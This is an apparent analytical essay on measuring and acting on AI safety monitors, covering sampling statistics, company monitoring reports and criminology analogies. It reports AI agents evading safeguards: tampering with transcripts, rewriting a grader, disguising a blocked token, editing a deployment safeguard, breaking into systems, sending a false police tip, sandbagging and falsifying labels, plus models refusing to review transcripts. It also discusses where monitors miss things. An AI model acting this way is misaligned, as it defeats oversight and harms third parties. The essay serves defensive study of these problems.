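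These numbers are much more favorable than those in the worked example. If the monitor read at least 20 million sessions, it raised a moderate alert in no more than one in 20,000. Even if all of those alerts were false, its specificity for moderate alerts would be at least 99.995 percent. At that rate, ten million sessions would produce at most 500 alerts, which a small team could read. Monitoring at this scale therefore need not produce a large volume of false alarms.

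The same numbers don't measure the monitor's sensitivity, because a monitor that missed most of the misbehavior would also have raised few alerts. The absence of top-severity alerts could mean that no top-severity event occurred or that the monitor missed one.

OpenAI said that the system covered 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mostly from unusual or local setups. That figure applies to only one kind of use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running a cybersecurity benchmark without such a monitor. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) disagrees with a physicist who cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging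 Face systems."

Henry is right that an absent monitor can't have failed. But OpenAI made its judgment about an incident it had already studied. Henry also reports that METR found the agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. These changes were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. High coverage is less useful if the agents can edit what the monitor reads.

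OpenAI's October 2026 account measures sensitivity more directly, by testing monitors on recorded incidents. It reports detection rates by alert level and by the model used as the monitor. The alert level matters because a monitor can flag an incident without rating it as urgent. A hypothetical monitor that flagged 95 percent of incidents, but only 60 percent at a level high enough to reach a person, would have a useful sensitivity of 60 percent. The comparison between models shows how much sensitivity a developer would lose by using a cheaper one.

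Recorded incidents are a biased sample because they include only those that a monitor, an employee or an outsider noticed. The incidents nobody noticed are probably the hardest to detect, so monitors' sensitivity is likely to be higher on recorded incidents than on all incidents. OpenAI's simulated attacks can fill some of this gap if they resemble what a misaligned model would really do.

Hall and Thompson compared AI auditors with people, using agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labeled. When allowed to flag 5 percent of the harmless transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared some code with the program grading it and rewrote the scoring function so that it would always pass. Every auditor agreed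 with the human reviewers on this case. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, and Hall and Thompson left them out rather than change the instructions.

If a failure happens in one session in a million, an auditor with a 5 percent false positive rate would raise about 500,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions that contain only about 10 failures. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common bad behavior is. Such estimates work when the behavior is fairly common. If an auditor flags a share *q* of all sessions, the base rate is (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), where *s* is the share of bad sessions it flags and *f* is its false positive rate. With *q* at 20 percent, *s* at 80 and *f* at 5, the base rate is 20 percent. With a base rate of one in a million,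 the auditor would flag 5.000075 percent of sessions instead of 5 percent, and nobody knows a false positive rate precisely enough to detect that difference.

Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for misuse by users. A short instruction added after each of Claude's responses prompts it to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

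Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so the true sensitivity could be lower or higher. If the stronger classifier caught only half of the harmful conversations, and self-assessment caught none of the others, self-assessment's true sensitivity would be 39 percent. But some of self-assessment's apparent false alarms may be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The higher figure for high-priority cases is also encouraging if the main concern is the most dangerous sessions.

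### Looking for what the monitor missed

A developer can measure positive predictive value by reviewing the flagged sessions. They can estimate the false positive rate almost as easily, because nearly all sessions are harmless. Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because it depends on how many dangerous sessions the monitor missed. If the monitor found eight, the log of alerts would look the same whether there were eight in all, or ten, or 80.

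The only way to find out whether a monitor misses dangerous sessions is to check sessions it didn't flag. OpenAI gives a random 5 percent of sessions a closer review, whether or not an earlier layer flagged them. Each missed session therefore has a 5 percent chance of being in the sample, however harmless it appeared. If careful review of the sample found three missed cases, the best estimate would be about 60 across all sessions.

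A sample of this size is likely to reveal that a monitor misses many dangerous sessions, but much less likely to reveal that it misses a few. In the worked example, the monitor missed two dangerous sessions, and the chance that a 5 percent sample would include neither is 0.95², or about 90 percent. The developer would most likely find no misses and would have to decide how to interpret that result.

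Drug researchers face this question when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they followed and for how long. To account for the number of patients, researchers use the rule of three, which also gave the 3/*n* limit for test sessions in the discussion of retraining. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a trial of *n* patients would have had at least one case more than 95 percent of the time. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of it in the medical literature back to 1975.

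A 5 percent sample of 10 million sessions contains 500,000. If reviewers check all of them and find no dangerous session, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 3 in 500,000, or 60 in 10 million. The monitor has found eight dangerous sessions, so its sensitivity could be as low as 8/68, or about 12 percent. The 60 is an upper limit on the number missed, not an estimate, and the true number may well be zero. Drug regulators use the same rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is.

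A larger sample lowers the limit slowly. To be 95 percent confident that the monitor had missed no more than about four dangerous sessions, the developer would have to review half of all sessions and find no dangerous ones. Sampling unevenly is more efficient. If 50,000 of the sessions had access to live credentials, the developer could review all of them with a tenth of the effort of reviewing 500,000, and find any dangerous ones. The limit for the remaining sessions would still depend on how many of them the developer sampled.

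All of this assumes that the reviewers recognize every dangerous session in the sample. If they catch only 80 percent, the limit rises from 60 to 75. People can't read 500,000 sessions, and even automated review would cost $150 million at METR's rate of roughly $300 per transcript, though its transcripts were unusually long. The review therefore has to use cheaper models. A model with 99.9 percent specificity would wrongly flag 500 of the sampled sessions, which a person would then have to check.

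Correlated errors are a more serious problem than cost. If the reviewer misses the same sessions the monitor missed, even a review of all 10 million would find nothing. The sample is informative only to the extent that the review is better than the monitor or relies on different evidence.

Users' complaints can expose kinds of failure that nobody thought to tell the monitor about. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes detecting and diagnosing failures by using reasoning models to analyze how people respond to a model's answers. But the user has to notice the failure, so the approach works well for a wrong answer or a deleted file but poorly for an agent that works unattended or successfully hides what it did.

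Comparing the results of two monitors can also help to estimate how many dangerous sessions each one misses. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed. Suppose one monitor finds eight dangerous sessions, another finds five, and four of these are the same. The second monitor found half of the first one's sessions, so if their errors are independent, it probably found about half of all dangerous sessions. Since it found five, the total is about ten. The two monitors found nine different sessions between them, so they both missed about one. If the monitors tend to miss the same sessions, however, this estimate will be too low.

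### What GovAI wants companies to publish

Outsiders know much less about these monitors than the companies do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, examines what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about monitoring their internal agents. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. It uses "offline monitoring" to mean reviewing an agent's actions after the agent has taken them. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take.

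GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge from the published information how effective Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring was. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks but not how many of those flags reached a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flags before review. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI pointed out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

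It recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers then escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might carry out.

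The first three recommendations cover every stage at which a monitoring system can miss an attack. Suppose a company monitors 99 percent of its agents' work, and its monitor flags 90 percent of the attacks it sees. A later filter discards a third of those flags, and human reviewers escalate 80 percent of the rest. The company then catches 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.8, or about 48 percent of attacks. If it published only the monitor's detection rate, readers would see 90 percent. Separate coverage figures for each type of deployment would also have helped outsiders before July, because OpenAI's 99.9 percent coverage of coding traffic did not extend to the benchmark where the trouble began.

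A test of a monitor is only as good as the attacks it uses. Researchers often create a synthetic attack by telling a model to pursue a harmful side task and then removing that instruction from the transcript. The model may mention its "side task" in its reasoning, or explain that it is attacking because someone asked it to. A monitor can easily catch such a transcript, but a model with its own reasons to hide might leave no such clue. If researchers make the attacks subtler, so that the model's reasoning no longer gives them away, it can be unclear whether a transcript contains an attack at all. Tests work best when researchers can verify the harm in the sandbox, such as a stolen key, regardless of what the model appeared to intend.

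Publishing these figures could help a model evade detection, since a low coverage figure for some kind of work would show where misbehavior is less likely to be caught. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the March system considered this risk but thought making monitoring normal across the industry was more important. A capable model might act as though someone is watching everything anyway. The case for secrecy is stronger for details such as exact alert thresholds, which GovAI does not ask companies to disclose.

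Time to detection matters because offline monitoring catches an action only after the agent has taken it. A monitor that catches 90 percent of attacks a week later may prevent less harm than one that catches half within a minute.

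## Whether acting on the flagged few prevents the harm

In the earlier formula for targeting, *e* was the share of harm that an intervention prevents in the sessions a monitor catches. The examples assumed a value of 0.5, but AI developers have published little evidence about the real value. Criminologists have more evidence, because courts and police forces have long tried to reduce crime by acting on the few people or places that account for much of it.

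### Longer sentences for high-rate offenders

A burglar in prison can't break into houses. Criminologists call this effect incapacitation, and its size depends on how many crimes the prisoner would otherwise have committed. In *Selective Incapacitation* (1982), Greenwood and Abrahamse of the RAND Corporation suggested preventing more crime with the same number of prison cells by giving long sentences to offenders likely to commit many crimes and shorter sentences to the rest.

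They used a 1977 survey of about 2,100 male inmates in California, Michigan and Texas, who reported how often they had committed crimes. Half of those who admitted to robbery had committed fewer than five a year, while a tenth had committed more than 87. Greenwood and Abrahamse then looked for facts about an inmate that went with a high rate, and built a scale from seven of them. An offender gets one point for each of these:

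1. Spending more than half of the two years before the latest arrest in custody.
2. An earlier conviction for the same type of crime.
3. A conviction before the age of 16.
4. Time in a state or federal juvenile facility.
5. Using heroin or barbiturates in the two years before the arrest.
6. Using heroin or barbiturates as a juvenile.
7. Having a job for less than half of the two years before the arrest.

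A score of 0 or 1 predicts a low rate of offending, 2 or 3 a medium rate, and 4 or more a high rate. These are the average numbers of crimes per year that convicted robbers and burglars in each group reported:

| Crime and state | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery, California | 2.2 | 11.0 | 30.9 |
| Robbery, Michigan | 6.1 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
| Robbery, Texas | 1.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
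| Burglary, California | 12.6 | 87.6 | 156.3 |
| Burglary, Michigan | 71.6 | 34.0 | 101.4 |
| Burglary, Texas | 6.0 | 20.5 | 51.1 |

On these figures, a year in prison for a high-scoring California robber prevents about 14 times as many robberies as a year for a low-scoring one. Greenwood and Abrahamse estimated that California could reduce robbery by 15 percent while locking up 5 percent fewer robbers. Lengthening every robber's sentence to get the same reduction would take 25 percent more prisoners. *Criminal Careers and Career Criminals*, a National Academies volume, cites another of Greenwood's estimates, a 20 percent reduction in California robberies with no increase in the prison population. The gains were much smaller in Texas, where inmates reported fewer crimes. A 10 percent reduction in robbery there would take 30 percent more imprisoned robbers.

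These were calculations, not results from a trial. Greenwood and Abrahamse chose the seven factors and measured the scale's accuracy on the same inmates, and a scale usually does worse on new people. It already did badly on Michigan's burglars, among whom the predicted low-rate group reported twice as many burglaries as the medium-rate group. *Predicting the Career Criminal*, a later test of the scale, noted that no large replication had yet supported the proposal. A 1999 analysis by Kathleen Auerhahn found that the scale identified low-rate offenders reasonably well but wrongly labeled many people as high-rate. Greenwood and Abrahamse had expected objections about misclassified offenders, and argued that judges and parole boards already sentence partly by predicted risk and make more such mistakes because their methods are less accurate.

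The idea transfers poorly to individual AI instances. Imprisoning a frequent robber is worthwhile because the robber would otherwise keep robbing people for years. Stopping an instance prevents only what it would have done in the rest of its session. A developer therefore also has to act on the accounts, settings or weights that outlast it.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on a list of those it considered most likely to be involved in gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had scored people with arrest records by their connections to homicide victims. A person's score rose if they had been arrested with someone who later became a victim, or with an associate of that victim. The department adjusted the resulting list and sent it to the commanders of its 22 districts.

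*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with a statistically matched group who were not on it. Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of becoming a homicide or shooting victim. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this rests on only nine arrests in the listed group. Police told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, so the list may have helped to solve shootings without preventing any.

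After the list was introduced, the city had about 3.9 fewer homicides a month than the long-term trend predicted. Saunders and colleagues repeated the calculation with false starting dates in each of the previous six months, and the estimated drop was larger every time, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

The result was disappointing partly because the list included so few of the people who were killed. People on it died by homicide at about 233 times the rate of Chicagoans without a criminal record, but they made up only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year, so protecting everyone on the list perfectly would have prevented only three of those deaths.

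The police also had no clear plan for protecting anyone. Commanders received the names without specific instructions, and most told their officers to visit the people on the list or talk to them when they saw them. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at the department's management meetings. People on the list were about 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded stop or conversation with police, but officers had little guidance on what to say.

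Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether the approach was wrong or the police had barely tried it. The numbers were also small, so their estimate for shooting victims is compatible with anything from a 63 percent reduction in risk to a 75 percent increase. The study therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect on the people listed. The model's developers later reported much better predictions, with 29 percent of the 400 highest-ranked people involved in gun violence over 18 months. Officers would still need a good intervention, though better predictions would make it more valuable.

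An AI company could repeat this mistake by building a sensitive monitor without deciding who may act on its alerts, or how. The list also mixed people likely to shoot someone with people likely to be shot, which commanders found a problem because the two groups need different responses. Flagged sessions need a similar distinction. An alert about an AI agent deleting files should go to the user, but one about a user seeking a nerve agent has to go to someone else.

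### Acting on groups and places

Other programs aimed at small numbers of offenders look more promising. In focused deterrence, police and community partners tell members of violent groups directly that more violence will bring a concentrated response, and often offer help to those who want to stop. Saunders and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Anthony Braga and David Weisburd, which pooled earlier evaluations and found these programs promising for reducing crime and violence in a community.

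Nearly all the evaluations measured crime in the community and did not track the people the police had warned, so they can't show whether those people changed their behavior or something else reduced crime. But if the aim is to reduce total harm, the community rate is the better measure, because it would not fall if new offenders replaced those who stopped. The police and their partners also picked the targets by hand, so the results are weak evidence about lists made by an algorithm.

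Hot-spots policing concentrates patrols on the few addresses or blocks with the most crime. According to Saunders and colleagues, programs aimed at places have had more success than other kinds of crime control. The evidence for adding prediction software is mixed. In one field experiment, the software picked better places than crime analysts did, and crime fell more, but its developers co-wrote the study. Another experiment found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hot-spots policing. Both experiments compared ways of choosing places, so neither measured how much the patrols helped.

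Police who patrol a dangerous block don't have to predict who will commit the next crime there. Likewise, a developer can restrict or watch a setting where agents have wide access without knowing which instance will misuse that access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Each case involved only one instance. All four happened in tests from the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Cutting that connection would have prevented all four break-ins.

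Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. But the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, so it was likely to miss any harmful sessions without them. The search is good evidence about sessions with internet access, but weaker evidence that other sessions are safe.

Anthropic used a response of this kind in October 2026, after finding that Claude had taken other unintended actions on real websites. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its internal systems for Astra. These measures apply to every instance in the setting, including the harmless ones. Without the internet, some tests will be less realistic and a few may be impossible, but customers are not affected.

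### Replacements, restarts and returning users

Greenwood and Abrahamse assumed that nobody takes an offender's place when a court imprisons them, and listed this among the assumptions that still needed testing. It is least plausible for crimes with customers, such as drug dealing, because the buyers still want drugs after a dealer's arrest and another dealer can supply them. A burglar's arrest doesn't create the same opportunity for a replacement. If replacements commit half of the crimes that a prison term appears to prevent, the term's real benefit is half of its apparent benefit.

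For AI agents, the replacement is often the next attempt at the same task. Suppose the chance of a dangerous action in each attempt is *p*, and a monitor stops a share *m* of those actions in time. If nobody restarts a stopped task, the chance of harm is *p*(1 − *m*). If the user or the software restarts it until an attempt finishes, the chance is:

*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*)

When *p* is one in a million, restarting makes almost no difference, because the next attempt will almost certainly be harmless. But some tasks reliably provoke misbehavior, perhaps because an agent can complete them only by breaking a rule. When *p* is 0.9 and a monitor stops 90 percent of dangerous actions, the chance of harm is 9 percent without restarts and 47 percent with them. A developer should therefore let a task restart after one stop but send it to a person after two or three.

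An instance can also try another action when one is blocked. When a scanner stopped OpenAI's long-running model from using an authentication token, the model disguised the token and tried again. Pausing the whole session is safer than blocking one action, since an agent that is still running can keep looking for a way around the block.

When a developer bans a dangerous user's account, the account that replaces it usually belongs to the same person. The user may also move to another company's model, or to one they can run themselves. A ban still delays them and may deter less determined users, as a warning in a focused deterrence program may. The developer can find out how much bans help by looking for the same kind of misuse across all accounts afterward, rather than by counting the accounts it closed.

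### Improvements that would have happened anyway

People and places picked for an unusually bad record tend to do better afterward even if nobody intervenes, because the record was partly bad luck, which usually doesn't last. This is called regression to the mean.

For example, suppose 1,000 companies each run their own agents on a model, and all are equally risky, averaging one incident a month each. In any month, chance alone will give about 19 of these companies four or more incidents, for a total of about 80. The developer sends engineers to those 19 companies, but their work has no effect. The next month, the same companies will have about 19 incidents between them. That is a fall of about 76 percent, which the developer could wrongly credit to the engineers.

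The survey behind selective incapacitation may have a similar flaw. Police are more likely to catch people when they are committing more crimes than usual, so the rates inmates reported may overstate how much crime they would have gone on to commit.

The same problem can affect a test that replays past failures. If the unchanged model misbehaves only 40 percent of the time when those tasks are rerun, a worthless fix will appear to have removed 60 percent of the failures. The developer needs to rerun the old model on the same tasks and compare its failure rate with the new model's.

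Choosing at random which flagged cases receive the intervention is generally the best protection. Chicago's police refused to do this, so Saunders and colleagues had to construct a comparison group. AI developers can randomize more easily. They could send engineers to half of the 19 companies, or test different responses on copies of a flagged session in a sandbox, where the untreated copies can't hurt anyone.

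### Seconds, weeks and months

An intervention also has to arrive before the harm. Suppose the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the harm itself varies at random around an average of *μ*, following an exponential distribution (the usual model for waiting times). A response that takes time *D* then arrives early enough in a share exp(−*D*/*μ*) of cases:

| Average warning | Response after 1 minute | After 30 minutes | After 1 day |
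|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 61% | about 0% |
| 1 day | 99.9% | 98% | 37% |

In March 2026, OpenAI reported human review within 30 minutes for its internal coding agents. That would be fast enough for most harms that take a day to develop, but almost useless against an agent that misbehaves within a minute of the first warning sign.

Some harmful actions give almost no warning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behavior, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, but the Philadelphia police said they had received one of these forms. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent them a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

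Bot Mutiny's *Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic told the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote in it that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

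On September 28, Anthropic found the tip in its logs, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on October 7, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. Anthropic says that all the cases of this kind it has found had minimal real-world impact, but in this one the spam filter was the reason.

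Faster log review would have let Anthropic withdraw the tip sooner, perhaps before a detective spent time on it. Preventing the tip would have required a check before the model acted, such as a rule against submitting forms or a requirement for approval. A monitor running alongside the model would probably have been too late, because submitting a form takes a moment.

The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests went unnoticed for longer. One took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August. The company had already scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but that search had missed the set containing this one. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organizations in the first three cases had detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, praised Anthropic for disclosing the cases quickly but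 found it concerning that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can act much sooner, because it can pause the session before a person reviews it. A slow reply from the user delays the work but doesn't give the agent more time to do harm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the first several weeks after restoring access.

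The same model's unauthorized entry in the NanoGPT contest shows why the pause matters. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six record-setting entries in a row cited it, and Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest, also used it. This did no harm because the method was only a better way to train a small language model. If the upload had been a stolen password or a dangerous recipe, closing the submission quickly would not have contained it either. Pausing the session before the upload would have prevented the leak.

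The pause still depends on the user deciding well. Users want their task finished, and if most alerts are false, they will learn to press continue. At the positive predictive value in the earlier example, users would see about 1,250 false alarms for every correct one. For the most serious flags, it may be safer to have someone with no stake in the task decide.

### Responses that fit the strength of the evidence

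Saunders and colleagues point out that how many false positives are acceptable depends on what a program does to the people it flags. Mistakes matter little if the response is harmless and inexpensive, such as a friendly visit from a social worker, but they are a serious problem if it is invasive, such as an extra year in prison for someone who would not have offended again.

Briefly pausing 1,250 harmless sessions may be reasonable if it prevents a major break-in, but banning 1,250 innocent customers to stop one dangerous one would be very hard to justify. A developer can therefore let weak evidence trigger a closer automated check, require somewhat stronger evidence to pause a session, and close an account only when the evidence is strong.

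Astra's stricter standard for risky accounts gives OpenAI an option between doing nothing and closing the account. OpenAI can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) from users flagged as potentially high risk. This combines the population-wide and high-risk strategies, since the model learns the stricter behavior in training but applies it only to flagged users.

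Suppose a company has flagged 1,080 accounts, 80 of which belong to people looking for help with weapons. Banning them all would shut out 1,000 innocent customers. The company could instead make the model stricter for the flagged accounts. If one in 50 of the innocent customers' requests is on a dual-use subject, and the model refuses half of those, these customers would lose only 1 percent of their answers. Because this harms innocent customers less, the company could flag accounts on weaker evidence and so reach more of the dangerous users.

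Unlike stopping a session, the stricter standard can stay in place for the user's next conversation. It also gives a dangerous user less reason to open a new account than a ban does, because the model still works for most purposes and the user may not notice the change. But if they do open one, they get the normal standard until the company flags them again. Stricter refusals also do little about an agent that misbehaves while working for a harmless user.

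How much a wrong flag harms users also depends on what they do. A novelist might never notice the stricter standard, but for a virologist, who may ask mostly dual-use questions, it could be almost as bad as a ban. Such users need a quick way to get the normal standard back.

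## Whether training reaches the rarest failures

A broad training fix applies to every session, but it may lower the risk much more in some sessions than in others. Suppose 10 million sessions contain 1,000 misaligned actions that arise in common situations, such as a tool failing partway through a task, and 10 far more dangerous actions that arise only in an unusual situation nobody has thought of. If a fix halves the risk in every session, 500 common failures and 5 dangerous ones remain. If it instead removes every common failure but has no effect in the unusual situation, total failures fall by 99 percent rather than 50 percent, but all 10 dangerous ones remain.

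Testing would also make the fix for common failures look better. In a random sample of 100,000 sessions, a developer who had halved every risk would expect to see about five failures, while one who had removed only the common failures would have a 90 percent chance of seeing none.

Reinforcement learning can easily have this uneven effect, because a grader can penalize only what the model does during training, and a very rare action may never occur then. The model then has to rely on what it learned in other situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that such learning can carry over from one subject to another, but they measured average scores, which are a poor measure of failures this rare.

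### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, ran an early test of how far such lessons generalize. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes their attempt to train models not to scheme, that is, not to pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

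Researchers used deliberative alignment to train versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from a short set of written principles. The main principle prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. Others required the model to report violations, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it could not comply with the principles.

OpenAI and Apollo checked the result with 26 evaluations, which different researchers built using different methods so that the tests would not resemble the training. In these tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction.

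This is good evidence that training can change behavior in unfamiliar settings, but it doesn't show that the risk fell thirtyfold in each of them. OpenAI reported that rare but serious failures remained, and the training may have had little effect on the situations that caused them.

The improvement was also much smaller on prompts closer to ordinary use. OpenAI has an internal test made of conversations representative of real traffic, in which a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. Deception on this test fell by a little more than half, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two results differently and doesn't fully understand the gap. One possible reason is that the models could tell when they were being tested.

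### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

A year later, OpenAI published a wider set of comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | What counts as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises with a honeypot | Attacking the planted servers | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board for agents | Following its improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Blocked command | Retrying it or evading the block | 5% | 0% |
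| Labeling research data | Falsifying labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Warnings and access errors | Looking for a way around them | 64% | 19% |
| Workplace tasks, with a policy on asking for approval | Harmful unintended outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Simulated internal coding | Flag for serious misaligned behavior | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The honeypot test imitates the conditions that led to the Hugging Face incident. It uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI placed a second copy of the flag in the infrastructure around the exercise, where taking it required a substantial attack but was easier than solving the assigned problem. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3 percent of the time, so it had plenty of reason to look for a shortcut, but it never attacked the surrounding infrastructure.

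OpenAI warns that this zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test involved only two planted services and one kind of task. Even in this test, in 0.2 percent of cases, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents, as the agents in the real incident had done.

Apollo's test of data labeling shows how easily a small sample can miss this sort of remnant. Apollo checked whether models falsified data labels while working on a simulated research project about AI welfare. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification and reporting another zero in the table.

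In another 20,000 runs, Apollo explained in its prompts that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. At its earlier rate, it would have falsified data about 34 times. Some failures in the original runs were more than minor slips. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

### Simulating a deployment before release

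Most of these tests deliberately tempt the model, so their failure rates don't indicate how often it will misbehave in real use. The coding result comes from simulated deployment, a method that OpenAI designed to estimate those rates before release. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
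2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a model grade the replies for each known kind. The share it finds is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the developer is trying to predict, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared simulated sessions with real ones. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated session as real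 50 percent of the time. It did so 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had these resources and 11.6 percent when it didn't. The figure for Astra was 42.6 percent.

The forecasts are useful but sometimes badly wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast for the GPT-5 series was off by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate had changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a test made of difficult prompts.

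But the simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming it would behave like the previous model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use, and engineers may be able to reduce those differences.

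OpenAI ran its simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Sol and Astra. Its monitor flagged 73 of Sol's results and 34 of Astra's at severity 3 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 4. That is a 53 percent reduction, although with so few flags the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Flags of severity 1 or 2 fell by less, from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks. So in this comparison, at least, training seems to have reduced both serious and minor misbehavior.

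Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching for credentials more often. Its remaining serious failures also included tampering with safeguards. When a user asked it to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of code, Astra found that a safeguard allowed only the main branch to go live. It edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to use it.

### How large a sample a rare behavior needs

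Serious flags for Astra came up about once in 1,600 tasks, far more often than the one-in-a-million failures that worry developers most. A failure that rare would have about a 5 percent chance of appearing at least once in 54,218 tasks. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method couldn't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

For a behavior that occurs in one session in a million, these are the approximate sample sizes needed, assuming that the grader recognizes every case:

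| Aim | Simulated sessions |
|---|---|
| A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once | 3 million |
| A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least ten times | 16 million |
| An 80 percent chance of detecting that training has halved it | Nearly 50 million with each model |

Ten examples is a reasonable target when looking for a kind of failure that nobody has named yet. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would be certain to notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times. They had about 700,000 samples and allowed for up to ten new kinds, so they could rule out only those that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 turns.

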